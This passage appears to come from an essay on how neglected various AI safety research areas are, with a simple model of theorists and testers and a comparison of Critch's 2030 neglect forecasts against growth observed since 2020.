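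Large neighbouring fields can reduce these costs, depending on how much of their knowledge a newcomer can use. One commenter expected experience from other animal campaigns to transfer to campaigns for bait fish. Šimčikas agreed about campaigns to change laws, but less so about campaigns against companies, because companies that sell bait have few customers who care about animal welfare.

Existing work in other fields seems to cover a good deal of multi-principal alignment. Sourbut and colleagues built their theory of delegation games largely from existing ideas. A newcomer who wants to test whether a shared model chooses efficiently can take the prediction directly from Bernheim and Whinston.

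A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose progress requires both theorists and people who test trained systems, and equals √(*T* × *E*), where *T* and *E* are the numbers of people in each group.

| Theorists | Testers | Gain from one more theorist | Gain from one more tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.16 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.016 | 15 |

With 100 times as many theorists, an extra tester achieves ten times as much and an extra theorist achieves a tenth as much. Counting both groups together would raise *R* from 110 to 10,010, and the formula would wrongly imply that an extra tester had become about 90 times less valuable.

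The model exaggerates the benefit if most of the theorists work on unrelated questions. A commenter on *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* suggested that a field branches out as it grows, so a shrinking share of its new work comes near any particular problem outside its main interests. Past economics could then be more relevant on average than next year's economics. A large neighbouring field also supplies senior researchers who can train juniors, but another commenter doubted that they would have much useful advice about AI safety.

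Set-up costs also mean that the right answer can depend on who is asking. One new researcher might spend a year learning two literatures and publish little, while a funder who pays for twenty people can spread the cost of shared tests and training among them. A reader commenting on Šimčikas's essay therefore proposed that estimates of neglect should account for how much one is prepared to invest.

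### Critch's forecasts so far

Critch's forecasts for 2030 are among the few predictions about neglect in these fields that give a date. The table compares his scores with signs of growth since 2020. The third column gives each score's value in 2026, assuming it changes linearly from 2020 to 2030.

| Area | 2020 score and 2030 forecast | Straight-line value for 2026 | Signs of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
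| Preference learning | 1 → 0 | 0.4 | Developers commonly use it to train language models |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 4 → 0 | 1.6 | Wong and colleagues described it as expanding rapidly |
| Interpretability | 6 → 2 | 3.6 | One of the largest technical areas of AI safety in 2025, according to the summary of McAleese |
| Computational social choice | 5 → 4 | 4.4 | Several new results on human feedback since 2024 |
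| Accountability | 7 → 5 | 5.8 | Forum commenters saw rapid growth in related work, but gave no count |

All five areas seem to have moved in the direction he expected. This is a weak test, because AI research as a whole has grown and he predicted a fall in neglect for every area he scored. A proper test would be to count the papers in each area for 2020 and 2026, using the same search terms, and compare growth across the areas.

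His scores don't correspond to any fixed number of papers, either. He gave human-robot interaction 5, 4 and 3 for the three years, but wrote that he would have given it about 4, 3 and 2 if he had been scoring absolute size. Someone who checks a forecast against a headcount could therefore be off by about a point just because a headcount measures absolute size.

Critch's forecast for multi-agent reinforcement learning shows most clearly why it matters whether we count a whole field or only part of it. He predicted that the field would stop being neglected but would become no more civic-minded as it grew. Wong and colleagues called deep multi-agent learning young and fast-growing, which fits the first prediction. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey of the field, described research on making such systems trustworthy as "still in the early stages" and listed scaling to many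 people and many machines as an open challenge. Both predictions looked reasonable at that point, the first for the whole field and the second for the part closest to multi-principal alignment.

Newer work may make the first prediction harder to check. Many researchers now study groups of language models by changing their prompts, without using reinforcement learning to train them together. A search for "reinforcement learning" would miss these studies, even though they are about interacting AI agents.

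Critch predicted only a small fall in the neglect of computational social choice because he expected society's need for the field to grow along with its popularity. Research on voting rules and human feedback may have grown faster since 2024 than he expected, but paper counts can't show whether the field has become less neglected in his sense. If the number of researchers and the need for their work both doubled, his neglect score would stay the same.
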